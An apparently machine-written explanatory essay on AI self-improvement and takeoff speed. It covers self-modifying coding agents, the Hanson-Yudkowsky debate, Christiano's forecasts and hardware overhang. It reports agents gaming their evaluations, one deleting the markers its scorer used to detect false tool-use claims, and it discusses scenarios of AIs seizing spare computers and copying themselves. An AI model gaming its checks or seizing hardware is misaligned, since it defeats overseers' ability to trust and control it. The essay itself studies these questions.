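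A proof about expected rewards also needs a formal description of the world, and nobody has one for most interesting changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to an AI system that writes code. Whether the tool helps depends on how the underlying model was trained, which no axiom describes. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that some real improvements may be unprovable. Yampolskiy adds that, by the related Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot establish that everything it proves is true, which makes it hard for a program to show that a successor that reasons in the same way is reliable.

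Unprovable improvements did not worry Schmidhuber, because if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But engineers rarely prove that a change will help before they try it, and they keep it if it helps.

### Why a machine would want to, and why it might fail

Schmidhuber's machine improves itself because he designed it to. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently capable AI systems would tend to improve themselves whatever their purpose. A system whose only goal is to win at chess, for example, has to write a better algorithm only once to benefit in every later game. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that takes a long time to achieve, so a system could have reason to improve itself even if its designer never mentioned self-improvement.

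This argument explains why a system might want to improve itself, but it does not show that the system could do so or how large the gains would be. The motive also has exceptions. Schmidhuber noted that if a machine earns the most reward by repeating one simple action forever, it may delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher. H59 illustrates another problem, which is that a system able to change its own score may find it easier to raise the number than to do better work.

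Yampolskiy's review collects many more obstacles. Small errors might build up from one version to the next until the program could no longer judge its successors. Nobody knows how to test for intelligence well above the tester's own. The programmer Matt Mahoney proved that a self-improving program gains very little information without outside input, because anyone could reproduce its nth version from the original program and the number n, which takes only about log n digits to write down. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a short program can be extremely capable, and a program that runs experiments or reads new data gains information from outside.

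In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example of recursively self-improving software. He still thought an intelligence explosion was more likely than not, as he recalled in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017).

### Testing instead of proving

EURISKO had most needed a source of changes that usually make sense, and large language models supplied one. A model trained on a vast amount of human code can suggest plausible edits to a long program. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no practical version of Schmidhuber's machine was possible until such models arrived.

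The Darwin Gödel Machine, built by Zhang and colleagues at the University of British Columbia and the Tokyo company Sakana AI, drops the requirement for proof. It starts with one coding agent, a language model plus the code (scaffolding) that gives it tools and instructions. This agent can do little more than run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The agent examines records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it still runs and can edit code. Weak versions stay in the archive because they sometimes lead to better ones.

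After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a sample from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. On another benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had started making several attempts and choosing the best. The changes also improved results with models that had not been used during the rounds. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench sample and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

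Sakana AI also described a case much like H59. The team asked the system to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent removed the markers that the scoring program relied on to detect such claims, which raised its score without fixing the problem.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, applies a similar method to programs other than itself. It keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to alter some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) notes that a human programmer provides the instructions, the starting code and the evaluator. Google reported that AlphaEvolve had made one piece of code used to train its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%.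 AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini, so it helped speed up the training of the models it depends on, but the gain was very small. After a hundred successive 1% cuts, training would still take more than a third as long as before.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released a much simpler system called autoresearch. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* describes its three main files. One prepares the data and never changes. Another, written largely by AI, holds the instructions a person uses to steer the research. The third, about 630 lines long, contains a small language model and the code that trains it, and an AI agent may edit it freely. The agent makes a change, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the model predicts text better than before.

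In *The Karpathy Loop*, Kahn (2026) reports that Karpathy's agents ran 700 experiments in two days. According to The AI Corner, a newsletter, they found about 20 improvements to code that Karpathy had already spent months tuning. Together these cut the time needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, a 2019 model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agents did not improve themselves, though, because they ran on an outside model, such as Claude, that did not change during the experiments.

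AIDE², which Weco AI presented in July 2026, comes closer to the original idea because the program being improved is itself an AI researcher. According to AI Engineer, an outer loop rewrites an inner agent that does machine-learning research, then selects the better versions within a fixed testing budget. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that after eight days without human help, the resulting agent outperformed one that experts had tuned by hand for two years. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) adds that the run produced seven successive improvements, the gains carried over to unfamiliar tasks, and hidden tests reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it.

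### Improving, and getting better at improving

All four systems produce better programs, but Yampolskiy's definition of recursive self-improvement also requires that the system "gets better at getting better". In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, p is 0 for an improver that never changes and above 0 for one that becomes better at improving. A runaway requires p to be above 1.

The best evidence that p can be above 0 comes from a comparison by Zhang and colleagues. In a second version of their experiment, the original agent did all the rewriting, however good the rewritten agents became. Progress was quick at first but soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. The evolved agents were therefore better at improving agents than the original was. This is plausible, since rewriting an agent is programming, and they had become better at it.

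The experiment does not show that p is above 1. The scores did not rise faster and faster, and a percentage that cannot exceed 100 is a poor scale for detecting acceleration. The language model and the procedure for choosing which agents to develop also stayed fixed throughout. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes a later system, Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making changes can also be changed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges agents by how well their descendants perform, because an agent that programs well does not necessarily produce descendants that do.

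Reviewers disagree about whether any improved system has been better at producing the next improvement. Huxiu's overview finds insufficient public evidence that any has, and says that AIDE² has not shown it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen et al., 2026) concludes that systems have done so in limited settings, but that the process is neither unrestricted nor reliably accelerating. The second view fits Zhang and colleagues' comparison better. A more direct test would give the old and new versions the same budget to improve a third agent, and repeat this over many generations.

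Fixed tests are one reason the gains run out. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) explains that once an agent has learned everything its test can measure, further changes make no difference to the score and improvement stalls. The researchers it describes have developed a method meant to avoid this ceiling. A cleverer agent would not solve the problem, because some source of information outside the program has to show which changes are improvements.

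### Where was the source code?

In the seed AI picture, an AI's abilities would be written in code that it could read. In a neural network, they lie in the weights, which are numbers that training adjusts automatically. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, while the code that defines the network is only a few hundred lines long. An AI that read this code would learn how the network calculates with its weights, but almost nothing about why it can write a legal letter. Researchers can identify some of what the weights represent, but they cannot edit them the way a programmer edits code.

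This limits what a system can gain by editing its scaffolding. The Darwin Gödel Machine, using an older model, needed two weeks of evolution to reach 50% on its sample of SWE-bench problems. By the end of 2025, the best models could solve more than 70% of the benchmark's human-checked problems with a scaffold of about a hundred lines, so better weights had improved results more than better scaffolding had.

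Yudkowsky expected self-rewriting to come first and make a modest program intelligent. But programs that could usefully edit their own code appeared only after people had trained enormous networks on human writing. From roughly 2000 to 2014, when self-rewriting was the favourite explanation of how AI would run away, it contributed almost nothing to AI progress.

Defenders of the idea reply that it still holds if "source code" includes everything that produces the weights. Scaffolding, training code and training data can all be edited. Karpathy's 630 lines are the kind of short, readable program that a seed AI was supposed to improve, and the improvements his agents found also worked on larger models. In STaR, a method from 2022, a model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems, trains on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeats the process with its new weights. Zhang and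 colleagues expect that future agents could rewrite their own training scripts and train new models, though they left this out because of the cost.

The reply is a good one, but it means that each round of self-improvement can take much longer. An agent can test a new editing tool in minutes, but testing whether a new training method produces a better frontier model requires training one, which takes months in a data centre full of chips. A seed AI was supposed to need little more than a computer and its own code, but the modern version also needs chips, data and money on the scale of a large company. This bears on whether a single project could leave everyone else behind, a question Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in 2008.

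## Would one project race ahead, or would the whole economy speed up?

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this question for several weeks in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the posts along with later material. Both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and Hanson expected the world economy to start doubling every week to every month, after a transition of a few years at most. But they disagreed about whether a single program could go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

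### Many small improvements

Hanson began by asking readers to judge the business plan of an imagined firm called UberTool. The firm would build tools that helped improve one another, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs were low enough to take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson then offered the closest real case he knew. Douglas Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team used its own tools to make better ones, and was years ahead of everyone else. By the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding, and its members dispersed. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small improvements as well as crucial ideas, and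 that these improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users. He did not think Engelbart had missed a crucial idea.

Hanson thought minds were like this too. He distinguished an AI's architecture, its basic design, from its content, the many particular things it has learned. If content matters most, developers will adopt common standards, sell to one another and copy what works. The whole industry might then grow very fast without any project pulling far ahead. He saw the same pattern in the last two great accelerations in growth, farming and industry, whose pioneers did not end up owning everything, mainly because their knowledge spread to others.

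### One change in design

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was the difference between people and chimpanzees. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, and the two species share most of their DNA, but four chimpanzees together cannot do what one person can. He argued that a fairly small change in the brain's design had made farming, physics and space travel all possible.

He argued that people have achieved everything since then with brains of the same design. Writing and science improved what people could do with their brains, but nobody could use science to build a better brain and then do better science with it. He answered the Engelbart case the same way. A mouse makes a programmer somewhat more productive but doesn't improve the programmer's mind, so the loop is weak, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would be improving the thing that made the improvements.

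He expected such a loop either to die out quickly or to explode. Steady growth would need returns that diminished at exactly the right rate, and he thought an AI was unlikely to pass through this "keyhole". But the range of returns that would produce roughly steady growth is wider than he suggested. If growth follows the equation dA/dt = kA^p and the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 10 years when p is 1, about 14 years when p is 0.9 and about seven and a half when p is 1.1. Over a decade, all three would look much like ordinary compound growth.

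Yudkowsky also thought the gains would stay within one project, because AIs of different designs could not use each other's knowledge. If two such AIs each learned what an apple is, they would store that knowledge in incompatible forms. AI researchers in 2008 hardly ever bought learned knowledge from one another, because it was easier to train a new system from scratch. Hanson replied that young technologies nearly always start with many incompatible designs, and that customers and standards later reduce the number.

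This argument depended less on speed than the slogan "AI go FOOM" implied. Yudkowsky spoke of weeks or hours, but he also wrote that a takeoff lasting two years would serve his purposes equally well.

### How much growth would it take?

Hanson estimated that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings, to take over the world. Even twenty deep insights that each doubled its effectiveness would make it only a million times more effective. He had looked for such a run of insights in AI research and instead found "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts".

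Yudkowsky answered that he did not expect twenty orders of magnitude of improvement in a week. He imagined that it would take some years of work to reach a critical point, and that the AI would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it could build molecular machines, which would supply the rest. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, the same as Hanson's twenty insights would produce. The two men therefore differed partly because Hanson was measuring total economic capacity, while Yudkowsky was measuring the AI's own ability and assuming that molecular machines would turn it into economic capacity. If that assumption was wrong, a brilliant program would still have to acquire factories, customers and allies.

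Hanson and Yudkowsky never settled which evidence should count. Hanson relied on the economics of growth, which researchers had tested on many cases, and complained that Yudkowsky had invented his own concepts and not tested them on any. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's trend predicted the same doubling time whatever the next big innovation was. He argued that a drug that added five points to everyone's IQ and a machine that redesigned its own mind could hardly both lead to an economy that doubled every month. Hanson was right that the burden of proof lay with the more extreme claim, but Yudkowsky's objection is a good one, because three or four past accelerations are weak evidence about the effect of a cause that was absent from all of them.

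### Putting the argument into symbols

Chalmers's 2010 argument works whether the AI that designs the next one is a single program or a whole industry. It adds a distinction between two kinds of ability, which Chalmers calls G and H. G is an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and H is one that people care about for other reasons, such as doing science or taking over the world. An explosion in G matters only if H rises with it. If each generation is 10% better than the last at G, a hundredfold rise takes 49 generations, which is about a year if each generation takes a week and about 24 years if each takes six months. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that capable systems would not use their abilities, because of a disaster, a lack of motivation or a deliberate decision to prevent it.

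In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky asked why the leading country does not pull further and further ahead of the rest if knowledge brings increasing returns. His answer was that knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because no human gene ever reached the chimpanzee population. By the same reasoning, a takeoff would be local if AI projects' advances stayed within each project, as genes stay within a species, and global if they spread as knowledge does between countries.

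Yudkowsky still expected a local takeoff, chiefly because very high returns would outweigh everything else. If one trick led to superintelligence within five seconds, no rival would happen to find it in the same five seconds. In less extreme cases, the leader's advantage depends on how much capability grows during a rival's delay. If a rival always trails by three months, the leader is 19% ahead when capability doubles every year, eight times as capable when it doubles every month, and about 8,000 times as capable when it doubles every week. But this assumes that copying does not speed up along with research, a point Yudkowsky partly conceded. Chess programs had improved faster once their programmers shared code, and he wrote that this and Hanson's argument had made a shared takeoff "not completely unthinkable" to him.

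A shared takeoff might not include people. Yudkowsky pointed out that AIs might trade improvements that no human brain could install, which would leave humanity like a country cut off from world trade. During the debate, Hanson had argued that AIs would still respect human property, because they would need the same legal institutions to keep the peace among themselves.

In Bostrom's 2014 ratio of effort to difficulty, the speed of improvement depends heavily on the difficulty. Suppose a system already does nearly all the work of improving itself, so that the effort doubles whenever its capability does, and suppose its capability last doubled in 12 months. The next doubling requires twice as large a gain in capability.

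| When capability doubles, the difficulty of improving it | Speed of improvement | Next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| doubles | unchanged | 24 months |
| stays the same | twice as fast | 12 months |
| halves | four times as fast | 6 months |

All three systems have passed what Bostrom called the crossover, but only the last is running away. Bostrom gave reasons to expect difficulty to fall near the human level, including unused hardware and unread text. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* objected that these gains come only once and might be used up before that point, in which case the argument for speed would depend on a huge rise in effort.

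Bostrom also compared the length of a takeoff with the usual gap between rivals in developing important technologies, which he put at a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union, for example, tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. A takeoff lasting days would probably end before a second project began its own, while one lasting decades would probably involve many projects.

### A slightly worse version first

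In October 2017 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go only by playing against itself, had needed three days of training to surpass the version that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It beat that version 100 games to none. Yudkowsky argued that this favoured his side of the debate, because one fairly simple design had overtaken centuries of human knowledge of the game without human games to learn from or modules bought from other developers. Hanson replied that Go is a single task with exact rules, so a simple program's success at it was weak evidence about how complicated a general mind would have to be.

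The gain came suddenly and from architecture, as Yudkowsky expected, but it did not stay with one project, which fit Hanson's view better. DeepMind had published its method, and by May 2018 Facebook had built a similar program that beat leading professionals and released it for anyone to use.

The main argument for a gradual takeoff now came from *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody would build slightly worse AI before an extremely powerful system. That AI would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast as the extremely powerful system would bring. The extremely powerful system would therefore arrive in a world that was already changing rapidly.

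Christiano therefore forecast that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. But he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about his later exchange with Yudkowsky.

Chimpanzees are the obvious counterexample, since they are slightly less capable than people but have no economy. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for building technology, whereas companies do try to make AI useful, so they should find and sell the intermediate versions that evolution did not produce.

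In his 2021 dialogue with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted the first step and rejected the second. He said that an hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, it was almost critical and produced hardly any power. He also asked why no chimpanzees had got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He added that regulation would keep weaker AI out of much of the economy, just as it keeps a vaccine designed in a day from reaching patients for months. World output might therefore grow as usual until an AI arrived that did not need permission. Christiano's explanation of the chimpanzees removes them as evidence for a jump, but he needed evidence from technology to show that AI would improve smoothly.

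In a study completed in 2020, researchers at AI Impacts examined nearly 40 technological trends for sudden jumps. They found ten jumps that each amounted to more than a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. About a third of the trends contained at least one of the large jumps. That share overstates how common such jumps are, because the researchers chose many of the trends in the hope of finding one.

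The study supports Christiano's default but also shows exceptions to it. It is less direct evidence about his second step, because a technology can jump on one measure without jumping on others. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that the first ones delivered more explosive power per dollar.

### The Olympiad bet

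Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on, since both expected the next few years to look fairly normal. They eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In his February 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score by the end of 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had put the chance of a gold-medal score at 16% or more.

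In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced models that had solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky won, though both men had thought the result unlikely. He had given it at least twice the probability Christiano had, so by Bayes' rule the outcome should roughly double the odds an observer gives to the views behind his forecast, which is modest support. Neither model solved the hardest problem, which is consistent with Christiano's other forecast. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved.

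The bet also concerned when AI would reach a certain level, while the dispute was about whether it would get there in a jump. The Olympiad results favoured Christiano on the question of a jump. In July 2024 Google's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold, and took up to three days on some problems. A slightly worse system therefore did come a year before one that won gold, and it came sooner than Christiano had expected.

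### Large models and narrow leads

The AI that people built matches neither picture from 2008. Yudkowsky was further off about how it would be made. He reported that when someone asked whether he used neural networks, he answered "I think emphatically not", because he thought researchers had to understand intelligence before they could build it. In the same post he listed ways to avoid that work. The first was to raise enough money for a supercomputer as powerful as a brain and run the best available neural network on it, which is roughly what OpenAI and its rivals later did. He also suspected that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind roughly as capable as a person's, but the leading models needed data centres and, before long, billions of dollars.

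In his 2013 scenario, a self-improving AI would become clever enough to predict the shapes of proteins, then use this ability to build molecular machines and leave its rivals behind. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the prediction problem in 2020, but it was a specialised program that could not improve itself, and no takeoff followed.

Hanson was wrong on a different point, how AI would be built. He admired Cyc, Lenat's hand-written store of common sense, and thought no other source could match the scale of its content. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Language models, built by training a general architecture on text that nobody had prepared for them, have come much closer to human-level intelligence than Cyc did. He also guessed that brain emulations would come before AI designed by hand. He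 imagined an industry of many specialised products, but a few companies each train one very large model that can write code, translate and answer legal questions.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right. Hanson had told Yudkowsky that an AI would have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage", which the text of the Internet provides. Yudkowsky was right that a general learner could absorb it without anyone writing down the facts one at a time. Hanson was also right about convergence. The most valuable architectural insight of the period was the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Google researchers published it in 2017, and every leading laboratory adopted it.

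Leads have been short as well. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size or how it was trained, and Google and Anthropic had comparable models within about a year. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival with similar scores and published its method and weights. The two Olympiad results in 2025 came within days of each other. Secrecy has so far delayed competitors by months, which counts against the expectation that incompatible designs would keep gains inside one project.

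The small gap between laboratories today is weaker evidence against a local takeoff in the future. A lead of a few months matters little while capability takes many months to double, but by the arithmetic above it would be enormous if capability doubled every week. Laboratories that are close together today can therefore still end up far apart, unless copying advances becomes as fast as discovering them.

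Christiano's forecast about world output remains open. The world economy grew by about 3% in 2025, a rate at which it doubles roughly every 23 years, so there is no sign yet of a four-year or a one-year doubling. Systems that reason at the level of an Olympiad gold medallist have existed since 2025 without visibly changing that figure. This fits Yudkowsky's prediction that economic effects would lag far behind ability. It also counts against the second step of Christiano's argument if such systems count as only slightly worse than transformative ones. Christiano can reply that they are more than slightly worse, since they still could not run a laboratory or a business unaided, and that firms take years to reorganise around any new technology. But slow adoption also weakens his forecast, because if AI research moves faster than the firms that would use its results, a four-year doubling may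 not have time to happen before a one-year doubling.

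## Could spare computing power make the jump sudden?

Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff assumes that people will find uses for slightly worse AI before better AI arrives. If the software instead fails for decades while chips keep improving, the first program that works will have far more computing power available than it needs. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody develops the software. Many more systems would probably follow soon after the first. If the software arrives before the hardware is plentiful, early AI is expensive and stays rare.

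The size of the overhang depends on how long after the hardware the software arrives. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, software that arrives ten years after the hardware was good enough has 32 times the computing power it needs. After twenty years the surplus is about a thousandfold, and after thirty about 33,000-fold. The program's owners could use the surplus to run more copies, run each copy faster or build a larger version.

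Such a gain comes only once, so it cannot keep a runaway going, but it could make the start of one very abrupt.

### Why late AI might be sudden AI

Vinge raised the idea briefly in a 1993 talk. He thought that writing the software for a thinking machine would take many false starts, so such machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become "substantially more powerful" than the brain. He also expected their arrival to surprise even the researchers responsible, who might have been "just tweaking some parameters". He did not work out what the surplus hardware would do.

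*Implications of a software-limited singularity*, which Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg presented at a conference in Munich in October 2010, examined an argument they found in Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge that cheap brain-level hardware would lead to human-level software within about two decades. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises their case. Better hardware had helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, but in many areas the link was weak. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. Progress might therefore depend on rare insights and on experiments that researchers have to do one after another.

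If hardware holds AI back, the first human-level system will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford. That leaves little for extra copies, so any explosion can at first go only as fast as hardware grows. If software is the obstacle, hardware will have passed the necessary level long before the software is ready, and a sharp explosion is possible. Sandberg concluded that people optimistic about software should expect an early, gentle takeoff, and that pessimists should expect a late, violent one. He found it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth.

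This argument has two weak points. First, it treats software as all or nothing. If half-working programs are useful, companies will buy hardware to run them and use up the surplus along the way. Second, its premise about insights also counts against a sudden jump. Sandberg doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could match 1,000 people working for ten. If he was right, a sudden crowd of 10,000 AI researchers could not do so either, and the overhang would speed up AI research much less than its size suggests. This problem would be smaller with faster copies than with more numerous ones, although faster copies would still have to wait for their experiments.

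The idea still spread quickly. *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who warned that every year without the right algorithm added to a "massive hardware overhang", and that the first AI would also find "an Internet worth of computers" to take over. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon included a "computing overhang" in their 2012 survey of arguments for an intelligence explosion. In *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), Muehlhauser and Bostrom gave two reasons why control might pass to machines suddenly, a computing overhang and recursive self-improvement. They imagined AIs that thought thousands or millions of times faster than people and copied themselves across existing hardware until they outnumbered them.

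Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published the same year, added that a project could buy or rent more machines after its first success, even if none had been standing idle. A participant in *Superintelligence 6* replied that this fits "9 men in a basement" but not a government-funded Manhattan Project, which would have bought the machines already. The participant also noted that if the right algorithm fails completely until it suddenly works, the overhang makes the consequences larger but does not explain the discontinuity.

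### Build early, or never pause

Sandberg already saw that the argument had policy consequences. If late breakthroughs were the dangerous ones, people should try to solve the software problem early, pursue brain emulation while hardware was still scarce, or slow Moore's law. He expected few people to support the last option.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), thought it safest for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) to arrive soon and then improve slowly. He argued that an early arrival made "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang" more likely, because there would be less spare computing power. A slower takeoff would leave more time to solve safety problems by experiment.

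A year later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* pointed out that this would enlarge the overhang he had worried about. It predicted that he would not raise the full amount, but calculated that even 1% would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. In a later comment on the article, its author noted that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025.

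Altman's case for hurrying depended on chips being scarce when a new system arrived, but he was working to make them plentiful. His defenders can say that chips bought for AI are used immediately, so capability rises step by step and no unused stock builds up. This answers only part of the criticism, because owners can move chips from one job to another within days, and the more chips they have, the more copies of a new system they can run.

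Other people used the overhang to argue against a pause. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Critics answered that chipmakers would carry on during the pause, so developers could train much larger models as soon as it ended. AI Impacts looked for this kind of catch-up growth in other technologies and found no clear example. A reader objected that most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

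The objection is reasonable, but the effect may be modest. Epoch AI found that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a developer with the same budget could train with 2.2 times as much computing power after a two-year pause. The largest training runs have lately grown about fivefold a year, so this equals about six months of ordinary growth. A larger increase in computing power would require companies to keep buying chips throughout the pause. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Two more years at that rate would make it nine times as large, equal to about 16 months of growth in training runs. Developers would then make a large, sudden jump, but they would still be behind where they would have been without the pause. Research on algorithms could make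 the jump larger if the pause allowed it, while a pause that also covered chip production would mostly prevent the jump.

In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the case for hurrying. They argue that intelligence probably has thresholds, so an AI that needed a large part of the world's computing power might still be clever enough to discover algorithms and chip designs that soon made it possible to run a thousand faster AIs. They also doubt that meeting a series of ever smarter AIs as quickly as possible would teach anyone to build safe ones. They call Altman's argument an excuse and say his own chip-building showed that it was hollow. Their first argument is a conjecture about how much algorithms can improve. It is easier to check their point that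 even if training takes every available chip, those chips become free for other uses when training ends.

### Was there an idle stock?

So far AI has followed Sandberg's hardware-limited path. The leading systems came from the largest training runs, and the computing power used in those runs has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Nobody discovered a finished program that needed only a small fraction of existing computers. Chips were so scarce in May 2023 that Elon Musk called them "considerably harder to get than drugs", according to Obsolete.

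Something like an overhang had existed a decade earlier. Nvidia developed its graphics processors for video games, and gamers had bought millions of them before AI researchers found how well they suited neural networks. In 2012 a University of Toronto team used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, a program that won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Researchers then used more and more of these chips, and for some years they could increase their computing power much faster than the chips improved. No explosion followed, because a program that labels photographs cannot do AI research. By the time AI could help with research, companies were building chips and data centres specifically for AI.

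An overhang does not require idle machines, however, since owners can also take busy ones off other work. There is plenty of hardware to divert, because Epoch AI estimates that the top laboratories do not use much of the world's AI computing power. But the rest has other users, and their demand is growing. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that the world's capacity to run a given model was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the amount of text people ran through AI models was growing about tenfold. Anyone who wanted these chips for a new system would have to outbid, persuade or hack their current users.

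### What training leaves behind

The developer already has the hardware that Yudkowsky and Soares point to. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A dense model uses all of its N parameters for every token. To produce a token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. In training, it must also work backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which brings the total to about 6N operations per token. Suppose a developer trains a dense model over 90 days on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model.

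- Training takes 6N × 15 trillion operations.
- The same number of operations, at 2N per token, will generate 45 trillion tokens.
- Spread over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, that is 5.8 million tokens a second.
- At 10 tokens a second each, the cluster can run about 580,000 copies.

The size of the model cancels out, because a model twice as large needs a cluster twice as powerful to train it in the same time. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* uses a figure of about 380 words a minute for human thought, or a little over 8 tokens a second. So each copy would think at roughly human speed, day and night. A developer that had spent three months training one model could run more than half a million copies of it the next day.

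The calculation overstates the number of copies because it assumes that chips run models as efficiently as they train them. During training, a chip processes many tokens in parallel. When a model writes, it produces one token at a time, and the chips spend much of their time waiting for the model's parameters to arrive from memory. Serving many users together lets them share each fetch, but Epoch AI still assumes that chips running models achieve only 5% to 30% of their maximum speed. If the cluster reached 40% in training and 10% afterwards, the 580,000 copies would shrink to 145,000.

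Long inputs reduce the number of copies further, because the model has to consult everything it has read so far. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if it contained 128,000, as an agent's work often does. At 10 tokens a second per copy, the chips could run 2 billion copies of a leading open model with the shorter input, but only 50 million with the longer one.

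However, the example also leaves out the chips a developer uses for experiments, later stages of training and serving customers, which could run additional copies. Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, but this reduces the computation needed for training and for running them by the same proportion, so the result barely changes.

Copies are also easier to get than speed. By Epoch AI's figures, a rack of 72 chips running only one copy of a trillion-parameter model would write about 130 tokens a second, or perhaps 400 if a small helper model drafts the text first. These rates are 15 to 50 times the speed of human thought. Some specialised chips exceed a thousand tokens a second, but none comes near the millionfold speed-up in the older essays.

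### How many workers could one company run?

The number of copies is a poor measure of how much work they could do, since one copy may need far more words than a person to finish the same task. Epoch AI and Chan and colleagues therefore divide the tokens that OpenAI can produce in a day by the tokens needed for one day of human work. Their estimates depend heavily on how many tokens they assume a day of human work needs.

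| How the estimate defines a day's work | Tokens per working day | Workers on OpenAI's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed (Epoch AI) | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks (Epoch AI) | 0.8–8 million | 2.4–24 million |
| Tokens models used on AI research tasks (Chan and colleagues) | 500,000 | 20 million |

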